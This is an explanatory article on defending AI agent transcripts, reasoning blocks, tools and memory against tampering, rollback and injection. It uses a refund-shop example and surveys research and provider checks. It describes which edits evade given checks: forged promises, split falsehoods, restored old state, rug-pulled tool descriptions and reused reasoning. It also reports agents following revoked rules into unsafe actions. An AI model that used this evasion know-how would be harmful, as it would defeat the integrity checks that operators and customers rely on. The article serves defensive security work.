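Giovanny and colleagues present this as a second theorem. It also follows largely from the definitions, because they choose pieces that no check would flag. They ran 120 sessions with this type of attack, and no check raised an alarm, as expected. Whether the model then accepted the falsehood is more informative, and that depended on the attack. When they split a falsehood into separate statements, the models accepted it at the following rates.

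| Number of pieces | Model | Replies affirming the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5% |
| 6 | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.0% |
| 10 | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.1% |
| 6 | GLM-4.5-Air | 17.7% |

Splitting the falsehood into more pieces seems to make the attack more effective, although the difference between six and ten pieces is small enough to be chance. A second type of attack, using forged reasoning, never succeeded on either model. No version reached the 50% success threshold the researchers had set before the experiment, and they strengthened the attacks partway through. The results therefore establish that the checks can't detect a split falsehood, but give only a rough idea of how often such an attack would work.

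Detecting these attacks requires monitoring the whole conversation. The researchers recommend this, but they also cite a study in which a detector separated attacks from normal behavior almost perfectly in testing, then flagged nearly all harmless use that followed a similar pattern to the attacks.

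## Who can sign a transcript, and what do model providers check?

A hash check shows that a transcript still matches a saved fingerprint, but not who saved the fingerprint. A signature links the fingerprint to whoever holds the signing key. In the refund conversation, four parties could hold such a key: the model provider, the shop that runs the agent, the operator of the order system, and the customer.

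### Four possible signers

What a valid signature proves depends on who made it.

| Signer | What the signature proves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its model produced this reply | Whether the information the model received was true |
| Application server | The shop's server recorded this message in this form | Whether the shop recorded it honestly |
| Tool, such as the order system | The order system returned this result | Whether the order system's data was correct |
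| User | The customer sent this request | What the shop did with the request afterwards |

The best choice depends on who might cheat. If the shop fears only an intruder in its database, a MAC over the whole transcript is enough.

A MAC can't settle a dispute with a customer, though. If the customer says the agent promised a refund and the shop denies it, the customer would need a digital signature that the shop made when it sent the reply, or one from the model provider. Provider signatures would also reveal whether a shop employee had typed message 4, because the shop's server would sign that message like any other, but the provider would have no reason to sign text its model didn't write.

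A signature from the order system protects message 3 even if an intruder takes over the shop's agent software. But the signature must cover the order number and the tool call as well as the answer. Otherwise, someone could copy a signed result from another customer's order, where the refund period was still open.

User signatures require customers to keep a private key safe, which is a lot to ask of someone returning a purchase. The scheme from Xing and colleagues has this requirement because the user and the server both sign.

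### Signing one message or everything before it

Suppose the shop's server signs each of the five messages separately. As with separate MAC tags, an intruder can delete or move message 4 together with its signature, and the other signatures remain valid. The intruder can also copy in a signed message from another conversation, such as one where the agent correctly granted someone else an exception.

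The server can prevent all this by using its private key sk to sign each message's fingerprint from the hash chain, hᵢ, instead of the message alone:

sᵢ = Sign(sk, hᵢ)

Now s₅ covers all five messages, so it fails verification if message 4 is missing or out of place. The table compares the two methods when the intruder doesn't have the key.

| Edit | Each message signed alone | Each signature covers everything before it |
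|---|---|---|
| Alter the date in message 3 | Detected | Detected |
| Insert a promise that the intruder wrote | Detected | Detected |
| Insert a signed promise from another conversation | Not detected | Detected |
| Delete message 4 | Not detected | Detected |
| Move message 4 ahead of message 2 | Not detected | Detected |
| Restore the transcript as it stood after message 1 | Not detected | Not detected |

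The server could instead sign each message together with its number and a conversation ID, so that deleting message 4 would leave a visible gap. But if customers can reword their questions, each rewording produces another genuine set of messages with the same numbers, and an intruder could combine a question from one set with an answer from another. A signature over the whole history prevents this, because each answer is valid only after the messages that originally came before it.

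Even a legitimate change to an early message invalidates every later signature, so shortening or correcting a protected history takes extra work.

### How Anthropic's protection grew

Model providers already protect the model's reasoning, which is part of many replies. They don't want to show it in full, but the model may need it again on the next turn. Since the API can work without storing the conversation, the provider encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the developer, who returns it with the next request. Anthropic calls the encrypted package a thinking block. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block includes a signature that the API uses to verify that Claude generated it.

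In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), cryptographer Matthew Green describes tests of these encrypted packages from Anthropic and OpenAI. Any change to the encrypted text produced an error, but both companies accepted unaltered packages in the wrong order, in other conversations, and from other accounts. Signing each message separately has the same weakness.

Green also found that Anthropic's "signature" seems to work more like a MAC than a digital signature, with a secret key that only Anthropic holds. If so, a customer or a court can't use it to check a transcript.

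When Green reported the results, Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in reusing old blocks, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the finding. Green still advised both companies to stop accepting reasoning from other sessions and accounts. He also warns developers not to let visitors add their own encrypted reasoning to a chat, since this could make the model behave unpredictably. That warning applies to websites like those Kaya and colleagues studied, which accept the conversation history from the visitor's browser.

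Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the same weakness could expose private information. Their attacks stopped working after they notified the providers. They proposed that the protection should also cover the user, the conversation and the exact history before each block. They acknowledged that providers might then have to redesign how they shorten conversations and switch models to avoid invalidating genuine blocks.

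Anthropic's prefix check works much like this proposal. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

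The check also covers customers who use these models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many model providers, warns that enforcement for Fable 5.1 depends on which provider handles the request.

If the history has changed, the API rejects the request. The error message in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* includes the phrase "is bound to a different conversation" and the position of the affected block, but not the text that changed. Developers can have the API drop the affected blocks instead, and the model then answers without that reasoning. Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary measure, because the model may have to generate more text.

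Four of the models (Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) also bind each thinking block to an account. If an unrelated account sends the block, the API drops it without returning an error. This helps keep a leaked transcript from exposing the private reasoning inside it.

Anthropic introduced the prefix check to hinder unauthorized distillation, the training of another model on Claude's output. Companies that do this often edit earlier turns to get at Claude's reasoning, so the check targets the account holder who sends the requests. Anthropic only needs to check requests that contain a thinking block, because that is where the reasoning is. Someone seeking a false refund has no use for the reasoning, and this difference explains most of the gaps in the protection the check gives a shop.

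### The prefix check and the refund conversation

Suppose the model reasoned before the order lookup in message 2 and before the refusal in message 4, so both messages contain a thinking block. The customer has just sent message 5. The table shows what should happen if an intruder edits the store before the next call. These outcomes follow from Anthropic's documentation, not from a test.

| Edit | Result | Reason |
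|---|---|---|
| Change the date in message 3 | Error | The block in message 4 came after the original date |
| Change the shop's instructions to the agent | Error | Both blocks came after the original instructions |
| Move message 4 ahead of message 2 | Error | Both blocks now follow a different history |
| Reword the refusal in message 4 | No error | The refusal comes after the last block |
| Insert a promise after message 4 | No error | No block follows the promise |
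| Delete message 4 | No error | The block in message 4 is gone too |
| Restore the transcript as it stood after message 1 | No error | No blocks remain |

The forged promise gives the agent the clearest reason to pay, and the check doesn't detect it. When the model replies in message 6, any new thinking block will be tied to a history that includes the promise. If the shop later finds and removes the promise, the API will reject the corrected history. The developer version of Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* addresses this problem by telling developers who remove injected text to also remove every thinking block after it.

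Some conversations contain no thinking blocks. Developers can turn thinking off on Haiku 5.5 at most effort levels. They can also turn off the reasoning before a reply on Sonnet 5.5, which then returns only text if it has no tools. Even when thinking is on, a model may skip it for a simple request. Anthropic also lets developers omit thinking blocks from earlier turns, except while the model is still working with tools. An intruder who can edit the store can therefore remove the blocks too, and the API cannot distinguish this from a developer's normal choice.

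If the shop drops blocks to avoid errors, the model still receives the false date in message 3 but loses its own reasoning about the original date, which might have contradicted the forgery. The API can list the dropped blocks and the reason for each, so the shop can still learn of the edit if its harness records the list and someone investigates.

Switching models creates another gap, because a thinking block that the new model can't read never causes an error. For example, when Fable 5.2 declines a request, a developer can have Anthropic's API retry it with Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Neither can read Fable 5.2's thinking blocks, and neither is on Anthropic's list of models that run the prefix check. If the history had been edited, the replacement model would answer from it without any warning.

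The check does offer some protection, though Anthropic doesn't present it as a security benefit for users. On Fable 5.2, but not Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, the check treats a changed tool list as an edit, even if an outside server supplies the list. It should therefore expose some of the tool changes that Jin and colleagues worry about, in which an operator rewrites a tool's description after the user has approved it.

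The check is most useful when an agent works through a long task and reasons between tool calls. Each new block covers everything before it, so only the most recent steps are unprotected. In a short chat, those steps may be most of the conversation.

### Google's thought signatures

Google's equivalent of a thinking block is a thought signature, an encrypted record of the model's reasoning. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 models attach one to each response that contains a function call (Google's term for a tool call). If the model makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature. The API rejects the next request if a required signature is missing.

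This rule applies only to function calls in the current turn, which begins with the user's latest ordinary message. When the refund customer sends message 5, a new turn begins, so the API no longer requires a signature for the order lookup in message 2. Replies without function calls can also have a signature. Leaving it out doesn't cause an error, but Google warns that the model's answers may be worse.

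Google also documents a way to skip validation for function calls that the model didn't make, though it strongly discourages adding such calls. A developer might need this when moving a conversation from another company's model, or when the application has run a tool on its own. A valid request therefore doesn't prove that Gemini chose every call in its history.

The documentation doesn't describe checking a signature against the messages before it. Thought signatures help the model continue its reasoning, but they give the shop almost no protection against someone who edits a stored transcript.

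### OpenAI's two ways to keep a conversation

OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes two approaches with very different security. In one, the developer stores the history, including the model's encrypted reasoning, and sends it back with each request. OpenAI doesn't describe any check that the other messages are unchanged, and its sample code includes an assistant turn that the developer wrote. OpenAI's *Changelog* announces no such check between late May and 5 November 2026.

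The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI ties encrypted reasoning to an account. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes a problem in February 2026 at LiteLLM, whose software can spread requests across several accounts. OpenAI's API rejected encrypted reasoning because it came from a different organization. But Green reused reasoning across OpenAI accounts in May. OpenAI may have enforced the rule only in some cases, but neither source explains the difference.

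In the other approach, OpenAI stores the conversation. The developer sends the new message with an ID for the conversation or the previous response, and OpenAI supplies the earlier messages from its own copy. An intruder who can write only to the shop's database can't change the date in message 3, because the model doesn't read the shop's copy. Against this attack, OpenAI's storage protects more of the conversation than Anthropic's prefix check does, including the latest messages and replies without any reasoning.

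The shop still has to protect the ID. If an intruder replaces it with the ID of an earlier response, the model will continue from an older but genuine version of the conversation. Someone who steals the shop's API key may also be able to add messages. The shop also has to trust OpenAI's record, because the record has no signature that the shop or its customer could check independently.

OpenAI expanded this approach in September 2026 with its Agents API, offering to run the harness as well, including long-lasting sessions, summaries of older messages and recovery after failures. The shop then controls less of the transcript, which helps against intruders at the shop but makes it harder for the shop to verify the record for itself.

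### A2AS: a hash for each input

Researchers have also proposed protections that an application can add without the model provider's help. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include employees of Amazon, Google and Meta, presents a framework of five measures, including one called authenticated prompts. The software computes a hash for each piece of outside input, using information such as its source and content, and includes the hash in a label around the text. It can then reject or log any input that no longer matches its hash.

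In the refund conversation, the customer's messages and the order system's result would each have a hash, but the agent's refusal would not if the shop followed the framework's example, which leaves the assistant's replies unlabelled. A forged promise in an assistant turn would then have no hash to check. The framework also doesn't describe any link between one hash and the next, so deleting or reordering messages would leave the remaining hashes valid.

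The strength of each hash is also unclear. Neelou and colleagues compare authenticated prompts to requests signed with a secret key, but they don't specify a key for their own hashes. Without one, an intruder can recompute them. The hashes in their example have eight characters, though they may have been shortened for illustration. That length allows about 4.3 billion values, few enough for a computer to search for a match.

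The A2AS paper reports no experiments and leaves testing how well the framework protects the context to later work. Its three scenarios, a malicious invoice, email and log file, are all in-band attacks. In these scenarios, the hashes mainly help investigators trace the attack afterwards, while the other four measures are meant to stop it. A2AS is therefore more useful as a proposal for labelling inputs than as evidence that the labels protect a transcript.

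### Signed tool calls and a chain of results

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose a stronger design, in which the agent and its tools both sign their work. When the refund agent looks up an order, it signs the request together with a sequence number, which counts the steps so far. A checkpoint in front of the order system verifies the signature, compares the number with the one in the stored context, and checks that the shop's rules allow the request. The order system then performs the lookup and signs the result. Finally, the software adds the step to a hash chain:

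Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ r)

Here Hₙ is the previous fingerprint, σ is the agent's signature on the request, and r is the result. The sequence number goes up by one. The software also keeps a record of the two signatures and the fingerprints before and after the step. If an intruder changes the refund date, the result will no longer match the order system's signature or the chain.

The design also limits what the agent can do if it believes a false statement. Each instruction that the agent derives from the customer's request inherits the restrictions on that request. If A is the set of allowed resources and D is the set of forbidden ones, then at each step

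A(new) = A(previous) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organization)

D(new) = D(previous) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organization)

The symbol ∩ keeps only what all the sets have in common, and ∪ combines everything in them. So the allowed set can only shrink, and the forbidden set can only grow. If the shop allows the agent only to read orders during a conversation, no later step can authorize a payment, whatever the transcript contains.

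A tool can also require proof that an earlier step took place. For example, the refund system could block payment unless there is a signed record that a manager approved the exception. A forged message claiming approval might mislead the model, but it wouldn't provide that record. This is probably the design's most useful feature for the refund shop, because it doesn't depend on the model detecting anything.

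Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack across six categories, raised no false alarms and added 1.8% overhead. The categories include false context, replayed requests and combinations of harmless tool calls that lead to a forbidden result. However, they give only one representative attack for each category and don't state how many attacks or harmless requests they tested, or which models they used. They left the full evaluation for later appendices. For performance, they refer to an earlier report on the MACAW platform, which their system extends. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security.

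The perfect score also can't come entirely from cryptography. One of the six categories is rewording a forbidden request so that it seems harmless. The defence against this is an optional check that compares the current step with the user's original request, and a language model can make that comparison. One table in the paper lists this defence as advisory, while another lists its guarantee as cryptographic. The four theorems are better supported, but they mostly follow from how the rules combine permissions.

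The guarantees also assume that attackers can't break the cryptography, take over the registry that links agents to their keys, or alter the model provider's output. The shop has to write complete and correct rules, which Rajagopalan and Rao call the biggest limitation. An agent with a valid key can still misuse any permission it has.

The sequence number stops someone from resending an old request, because the number in the request no longer matches the one in the stored context. But if an intruder restores an old copy of the whole context, that restores the old number too, and new requests built on that copy will match it.

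## How can a system detect an old copy of its own state?

An old copy of a transcript or memory file passes every signature check because it is genuine. An intruder who restores it can also restore the old fingerprint stored beside it, so that the two still match.

Jin and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that reads a project memory file called AGENTS.md. Version 1 of the file lets the agent send confidential code to an outside review service, and version 2 withdraws that approval. An intruder can restore version 1 without forging anything, and the agent then sends the code to a service the project no longer trusts.

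The problem is older than language models. The messaging app Signal lets users back up secret keys under a short PIN, and it stores a count of wrong guesses so that nobody can try every PIN. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) explains how a dishonest cloud provider could defeat this count. The provider would make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and guess again. According to *Rollbaccine* (2025), a restarting program can't distinguish this attack from an ordinary crash, and Signal built its own protection against the attack.

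### Counters that only go up

A system can detect an old copy of its state with a monotonic counter, a piece of hardware whose value can rise but never fall. Each time a program saves its state, it raises the counter, say from 7 to 8, and includes the new value in the saved state. If someone restores the state marked 7, that number won't match the counter, which is at 8, and the program will stop.

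*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) describes a flaw in this method. If the computer crashes after raising the counter but before saving the new state, the newest state on disk is still marked 7. The program then refuses to run, even though nobody has attacked it. *Memoir* avoids this by letting the program repeat its last request after a crash, but only with the same input. This is safe if the program always gives the same result for the same state and input.

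A language model may not produce the same output when it repeats a step. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that rounding in graphics processors can change a model's output even at the setting meant to remove randomness. An agent therefore has to save the outcome of each step rather than rely on running the step again to recreate it.

Older hardware was also too slow for frequent updates. The standard for the security chip that Parno and colleagues used only requires the chip to support one counter increase every five seconds. The chip's protected memory lasts for about 100,000 writes, so writing once a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. *CRISP* (2024) describes similar limits on Intel's counters, though it found a more durable alternative in some flash storage. A counter also normally belongs to one machine, so a program can't simply move to another server and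 keep using it (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, 2017).

### Several machines instead of one

In *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), several machines keep track of one another's latest state, so an attacker has to reset all of them to pass off an old copy as current.

The system built by Angel and colleagues keeps an append-only ledger, a list that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The system's core runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor that isolate a program from the rest of the machine and from its operator. The hardware also signs a fingerprint of the program so that outsiders can verify which code is running, a process called remote attestation.

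Each protected machine holds the ledger's latest entry in memory and has no command to return to an earlier one. When an application asks for the latest entry, it includes a new random number, and the machines sign the number together with the entry. An attacker can't replay an old answer because it would contain the wrong number. A majority of the machines must sign, so the service keeps working if a few fail. In tests, requests took about 3 milliseconds with fast storage and up to about 30 with ordinary cloud storage.

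### How ElephantAgent checks an agent's state

ElephantAgent, the protocol from Jin and colleagues, uses this kind of ledger to protect the part of an agent's stored context that they call its contextual state. At step t, it consists of

Cₜ = ⟨Tₜ, Mₜ⟩

where Tₜ describes the tools (their names, descriptions, input and output formats, and permissions) and Mₜ is the memory. The memory includes long-term instructions such as AGENTS.md, the transcript, and any notes or other files selected for protection. The fingerprint of the whole state is hₜ = H(Cₜ).

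A component called the context guard, which runs in a TEE with the agent's harness, checks this state before each query:

1. The guard reads the current tools and memory and computes their fingerprint.
2. It sends the ledger a new random number and asks for the latest entry.
3. The ledger returns the entry's position and fingerprint, signed together with the random number.
4. The guard verifies the signature and compares the position and fingerprint with its own.
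5. If everything matches, the model receives the content that the guard checked. Otherwise, the query stops before the model receives anything.

Suppose the ledger recorded version 1 of AGENTS.md in entry 7 and version 2 in entry 8. An intruder restores version 1 along with every other local file from that time. The guard computes h₇ at position 7, but the ledger returns h₈ at position 8, so the agent stops.

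Jin and colleagues call the property they want contextual state continuity. It means that an agent acts only on the latest state that its authorized history has produced, and otherwise doesn't act. To define it formally, they imagine an ideal system that nobody can tamper with. The ideal system starts from the same approved state C₀ and receives the same queries, model outputs and tool results. After t completed steps, it reaches Cₜ. If the real agent is about to use a state Ĉ that it believes is number t̂, continuity requires

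(t̂, H(Ĉ)) = (t, hₜ)

Because H is collision-resistant, this equation means that Ĉ equals Cₜ. Jin and colleagues prove that their protocol has this property if the cryptography is sound and the TEEs, the guard and the ledger work as intended.

### Crashes and approved changes

After each query, the guard computes the new state, saves a sealed record of the pending change, adds the new fingerprint to the ledger, and finally updates the local files. After a crash, the guard compares the sealed record with the ledger. It finishes the update if the ledger contains the new fingerprint and discards the change otherwise. This avoids the deadlock that a simple counter can cause. The sealed record includes the tool calls and their results, so recovery doesn't depend on the model producing the same answer twice.

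Some legitimate changes happen outside the agent's queries, such as a user editing AGENTS.md by hand. The user must approve the edit, and the approval lists the file's exact content before and after. At the next query, the guard checks that the file has the approved new text. It then restores the old text in its own working copy, compares that copy with the ledger, and records the new version. An intruder can't reuse the approval after a later edit because the old text would no longer match the ledger.

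The same check detects when an operator rewrites a tool's description after the user has approved it, an attack known as a rug pull. The new description changes the state's fingerprint, so the agent stops. The fingerprint doesn't cover the code behind the tool, so an operator can still return false results without changing the description.

The user also has to approve the starting state, so any malicious instruction they overlook becomes part of the protected state.

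### Tests against other defences

Jin and colleagues added ElephantAgent to DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running agents, and compared it with five existing defences. Using the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, they ran two attacks ten times each against every defence. One attack changed a tool description, and the other restored an old state. Both aimed to make the agent leak confidential content, and the table shows whether it did.

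| Defence | How it works | Leak after changed tool description? | Leak after restored old state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MemGuard | A language model checks memories for consistency | Yes | Yes, in 7 of 10 trials |
| ACE | Analyzes where information flows | No | Yes |
| MemLineage | Signs every memory entry | Yes | Yes, in all 10 trials |
| Tool Result Parsing | Filters what tools return | Yes | Yes |
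| Tool pinning | Compares tools with their approved descriptions | No | Yes |
| ElephantAgent | Compares the whole state with the ledger | No | No |

MemLineage failed against the restored state because every old entry still had a valid signature. Tool pinning failed because the intruder restored the old list of approved tools along with the old policy. In the three trials where A-MemGuard prevented the leak, its language model happened to classify the old policy as unsafe for the task.

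The comparison favors ElephantAgent, since the other defences mostly examine content as it enters the context. The researchers also had to use another developer's version of MemLineage because the original code wasn't public. Still, the test shows that signing each entry, a common proposal for protecting agent memory, doesn't stop a rollback.

Ten trials without a leak are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, but the result comes from a hash check, so it doesn't depend on chance or on the model.

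The researchers also attacked the mechanism itself in 14 ways, with ten trials each. For example, they redirected the guard to a false ledger, crashed it halfway through an update, and rolled back its local records. All 140 attempts failed. The tests covered only attacks the designers had thought of, so they can't rule out a flaw the designers missed.

Such flaws can easily arise where the guard connects to the harness. DeepSeek Harness reloads AGENTS.md while the agent works, so a single check at the start wouldn't have been enough. It also leaves a short gap between inspecting a tool call and sending it. Before the researchers added a final check, changes made in that gap got past the guard in all four tests. Their guard has about 12,000 lines of code, and adapting it to another harness would require a similar search for gaps.

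### What the protection costs

On five coding tasks, ElephantAgent took 1.02 to 1.07 times as long as the unprotected harness, excluding differences caused by the model's own speed. It added 0.6 to 1.0 seconds per trial, and both completed all 50 trials. Contacting the ledger accounted for only about 0.06 seconds. Most of the delay came from the guard's local work, which grows with the size of the state because the guard hashes all of it each time. With a hash chain over the transcript, the guard would only need to hash the newest messages.

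The machines were all in one data center, and a ledger farther away would take longer to respond. The protection also requires servers with TEEs for both the harness and the ledger. Angel and colleagues warn that current TEEs don't protect against attackers with physical access to the machine, and their work doesn't cover software attacks that extract secrets from TEEs.

ElephantAgent is designed to put safety ahead of availability, so it stops whenever it can't reach the ledger. If most of the ledger's nodes fail, every agent that depends on them has to wait. In the test setup, three of the five nodes ran on the same machine, so losing that machine would have stopped the agent. An intruder can also end a session by deleting the sealed records, and the user must then approve the local files again before starting a new session.

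### Content that enters normally

The guard doesn't protect every file the agent might read. Build outputs and logs, for example, change too often for a stable fingerprint. Jin and colleagues tested this gap by adding a malicious notice to an unprotected file that the agent later read. The check didn't flag the notice in any of ten trials, because it entered the transcript as an ordinary tool result, as other prompt injections do.

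ElephantAgent can help undo the damage after an attack. In ten trials with an injected notice, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the verified history and asked it to find where unwanted instructions had entered. The model identified the correct step every time and raised no false alarms on ten clean histories. The guard then restored the last state before the notice, which took about 1.8 seconds, and closed the old ledger to prevent a return to the contaminated state. In all ten trials without ElephantAgent, the notice remained in the agent's context.

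But the researchers knew there was an injection to find, and each history had only five steps. In real use, someone has to suspect a problem first, and recovery also discards any legitimate work done after the injection.

### Restoring an old state on purpose

Recovery is a rollback that a trusted user requests. In *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) object that earlier protections treated every rollback as an attack, which prevented operators from recovering from mistakes. Their system allows rollbacks that a policy authorizes.

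Even an authorized rollback can be dangerous, because it doesn't undo what has happened outside the agent. If the shop restores the refund conversation to a point before the payment, the agent may pay again. Common agent tools such as LangGraph, Cursor and Claude Code let users make this kind of rollback.

Banks and payment services often prevent duplicate payments by giving each payment a unique reference and ignoring a second request with the same one. Zheng and colleagues tested this protection with a simulated bank and an agent that wrote its own references. After each restore, the agent wrote a new reference, and the bank paid twice in all ten trials, which it never did without a restore. The harness should therefore create the reference and keep it where a restore doesn't affect it. Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions that the system would consult after every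 restore, but they haven't built it.

Recording an action before taking it, rather than after, doesn't prevent errors when an agent is interrupted between the two steps. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, interrupted 96 simulated workflows between an outside action, such as a payment, and the record of it. When the action came first, the agent repeated it after recovery in 90 cases. When the record came first, the agent skipped the action in 93 cases, even though it had never happened.

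Wu and colleagues also tested recovery in 1,735 ordinary runs across five agent frameworks. Only 2.3% left an outside action unrecorded, mainly because few of the tasks involved outside services. In 67.2%, the restored agent combined information from different times. For example, an agent might restore a version of a repository from before it removed malware, but keep the clean result of a later scan. The 67.2% figure overstates the danger, since it includes any mismatch that could change the task's outcome. ElephantAgent might not detect the mismatch in the malware example, because it doesn't normally protect the files the agent is working on.

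### Revoked rules in an up-to-date store

A memory store can be the latest version and still contain outdated rules. Many memory systems keep revoked rules for their records and mark them as invalid. If the shop shortens its refund period, a search may return both the old rule and the new one. Checking the signatures and comparing the state with the ledger won't reveal the problem, because every signature is valid and the state matches.

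*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested how nine models act when a memory system returns a revoked rule along with its replacement. One of the two systems tested did this by default, and the other did it only after the researchers turned off a filter. Agents followed the revoked rule and took an unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials, and individual models' rates were between 15% and 60%. The models saw only the text of the two rules, with nothing to show which one was current. Telling them to ignore outdated rules lowered the rate only to 37.2%, while removing revoked rules from the search results lowered it to zero.

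That filter works only if the system has recorded that the rule is invalid. When the researchers announced the changes in ordinary text, three of the five systems they studied recorded none of the nine revocations. Shen and colleagues therefore built a filter that also looks for conflicting rules and withholds the older one. An early version inferred which rule was older from the order of the search results. On one system, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both rules when it can't determine which is older and reports the conflict to the application.

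## What does forward-secure logging add after a break-in?

A MAC stops protecting the transcript if an intruder takes over the machine that runs the harness, because the secret key is there too. ElephantAgent addresses this threat with protected hardware. Forward-secure logging needs no special hardware. The machine changes its key regularly and erases the old one, so stealing the current key doesn't help an intruder forge entries from before the last key change.

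Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit the cryptographers Bellare and Yee with first defining this goal for audit logs, in work that began with a 1997 technical report. Bellare and Yee's design changes the key after each time period and ends each period with a log entry that gives the number of entries in that period.

### A new key for every entry

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) describes a version that changes the key after every entry. They published the scheme in a journal as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), and many later systems build on the scheme.

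The logging machine and a separate, trusted verifier start with the same secret key, k₁. For each message, the harness computes the usual hash chain fingerprint hᵢ. It then computes a tag and the next key:

tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ)

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

Finally, it erases kᵢ. Anyone who has k₃ can compute k₄, but because H is one-way, nobody can feasibly compute k₃ from k₄. The verifier still has k₁, so it can compute every later key and check every tag.

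Suppose an intruder takes over the shop's machine just after the harness has saved message 3 of the refund conversation and erased k₃.

| Message | Key needed to forge it | Can the intruder get the key? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund request | k₁ | No, the harness erased it |
| 2. Tool call | k₂ | No, the harness erased it |
| 3. Tool result | k₃ | No, the harness erased it |
| 4. The agent's reply | k₄ | Yes, it is on the machine |
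| 5. The customer's next message | k₅ | Yes, by hashing k₄ |

The intruder can't change the date in message 3 without invalidating its tag, but can add a false message 4 in which the agent grants an exception, and the verifier will accept it. Schneier and Kelsey consider this unavoidable, since a machine under an attacker's control will log whatever the attacker wants.

The protection also depends on the harness erasing the keys. If the intruder arrives before the harness has erased k₃, message 3 is exposed too. A backup or memory snapshot that contains k₁ would expose the entire log.

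The verifier has to check every tag, not just the last one. Schneier and Kelsey describe a shortcut in which an auditor recomputes the hash chain and asks the trusted machine to check only the last tag, since the last fingerprint depends on every message. Ma and Tsudik found that an intruder can get past this check. In the refund example, the intruder changes the date in message 3, recomputes the fingerprints, and uses k₄ and k₅ to make valid tags for messages 4 and 5. The chain is then consistent and the last tag is valid, so only the old tag on message 3 reveals the edit.

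Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from kᵢ, so an intruder can't read older entries. This is useful for a separate audit log, but it wouldn't work for the transcript itself, because the harness has to send old messages to the model again on every turn and couldn't read them after erasing the keys.

### Logs that end too early

An intruder has good reason to remove the entries just before the break-in, since they may show how it happened. As with an ordinary hash chain, the intruder could delete message 3 and its tag, and messages 1 and 2 would still be valid. The intruder couldn't write a new message 3, because that would require k₃, so the log would have to end at message 2.

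Schneier and Kelsey say the trusted machine will notice such a deletion the next time the two machines communicate. Ma and Tsudik argue that the trusted machine can notice only if it knows how many entries to expect, but most systems log events at irregular intervals.

Marking the beginning and end of each log helps expose deletions. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the logging machine tells the trusted machine when it starts a log, so an intruder can't delete the whole log unnoticed. When the log is complete, the logging machine writes a closing entry and erases its last key. Nobody can then shorten the log undetected, because forging an earlier closing entry would require a key that has been erased.

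Until the log is closed, the harness can regularly report the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to the trusted machine. An intruder can then cut off only the entries since the last report. Schneier and Kelsey treat the reporting frequency as a trade-off that the operator can adjust. If the operator expects a break-in every minute, the harness should report at least once or twice a minute. Several machines can also record one another's latest fingerprints, so that hiding a change requires tampering with more than one log.

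Ma and Tsudik propose replacing the separate tags with a single tag for the whole log. In simplified form, the harness updates it after each message:

μᵢ = H(μᵢ₋₁ ‖ MAC(kᵢ, mᵢ))

The machine then erases the previous combined tag and the MAC for the new message. After message 3, the only tag it holds is the combined tag μ₃. An intruder who wants to remove message 3 needs μ₂, the combined tag for the first two messages, but can't recover it from μ₃, so the intruder has no valid tag for the shortened log.

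A combined tag also saves space because it stays the same size as the log grows, while Ma and Tsudik estimate that Schneier and Kelsey's scheme needs at least 64 bytes of security data per entry. But checking one entry means recomputing the tag for the whole log, and a failed check doesn't show which entry changed. An old backup that includes μ₂ would still pass, so the verifier also needs some way to know that the log is current.

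### Who can check the log?

These schemes share the usual weakness of a MAC. Anyone who can check the log, which here means anyone who knows k₁, can also forge it.

Ma and Tsudik reduce this problem by maintaining two combined tags with different starting keys, one for auditors and one for the trusted machine. A dishonest auditor could alter the log and deceive other auditors, but the trusted machine would find the change when it checked its own tag.

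Public-key versions use digital signatures instead, so the verifier needs no secret. An outside authority certifies the logging machine's public key, which stays the same while the private key changes after each entry. The private key can change only a fixed number of times, but the machine can use its last private key to certify a new public key.

These schemes require much more computation. Ma and Tsudik tested three on a laptop with a 1.73 GHz processor.

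| Scheme | Time to sign an entry and change the key | Time to verify 10,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| BLS-FssAgg | 30.0 ms | 331 seconds |
| AR-FssAgg | 11.7 ms | 81 seconds |
| BM-FssAgg | 5.6 ms | 21 seconds |

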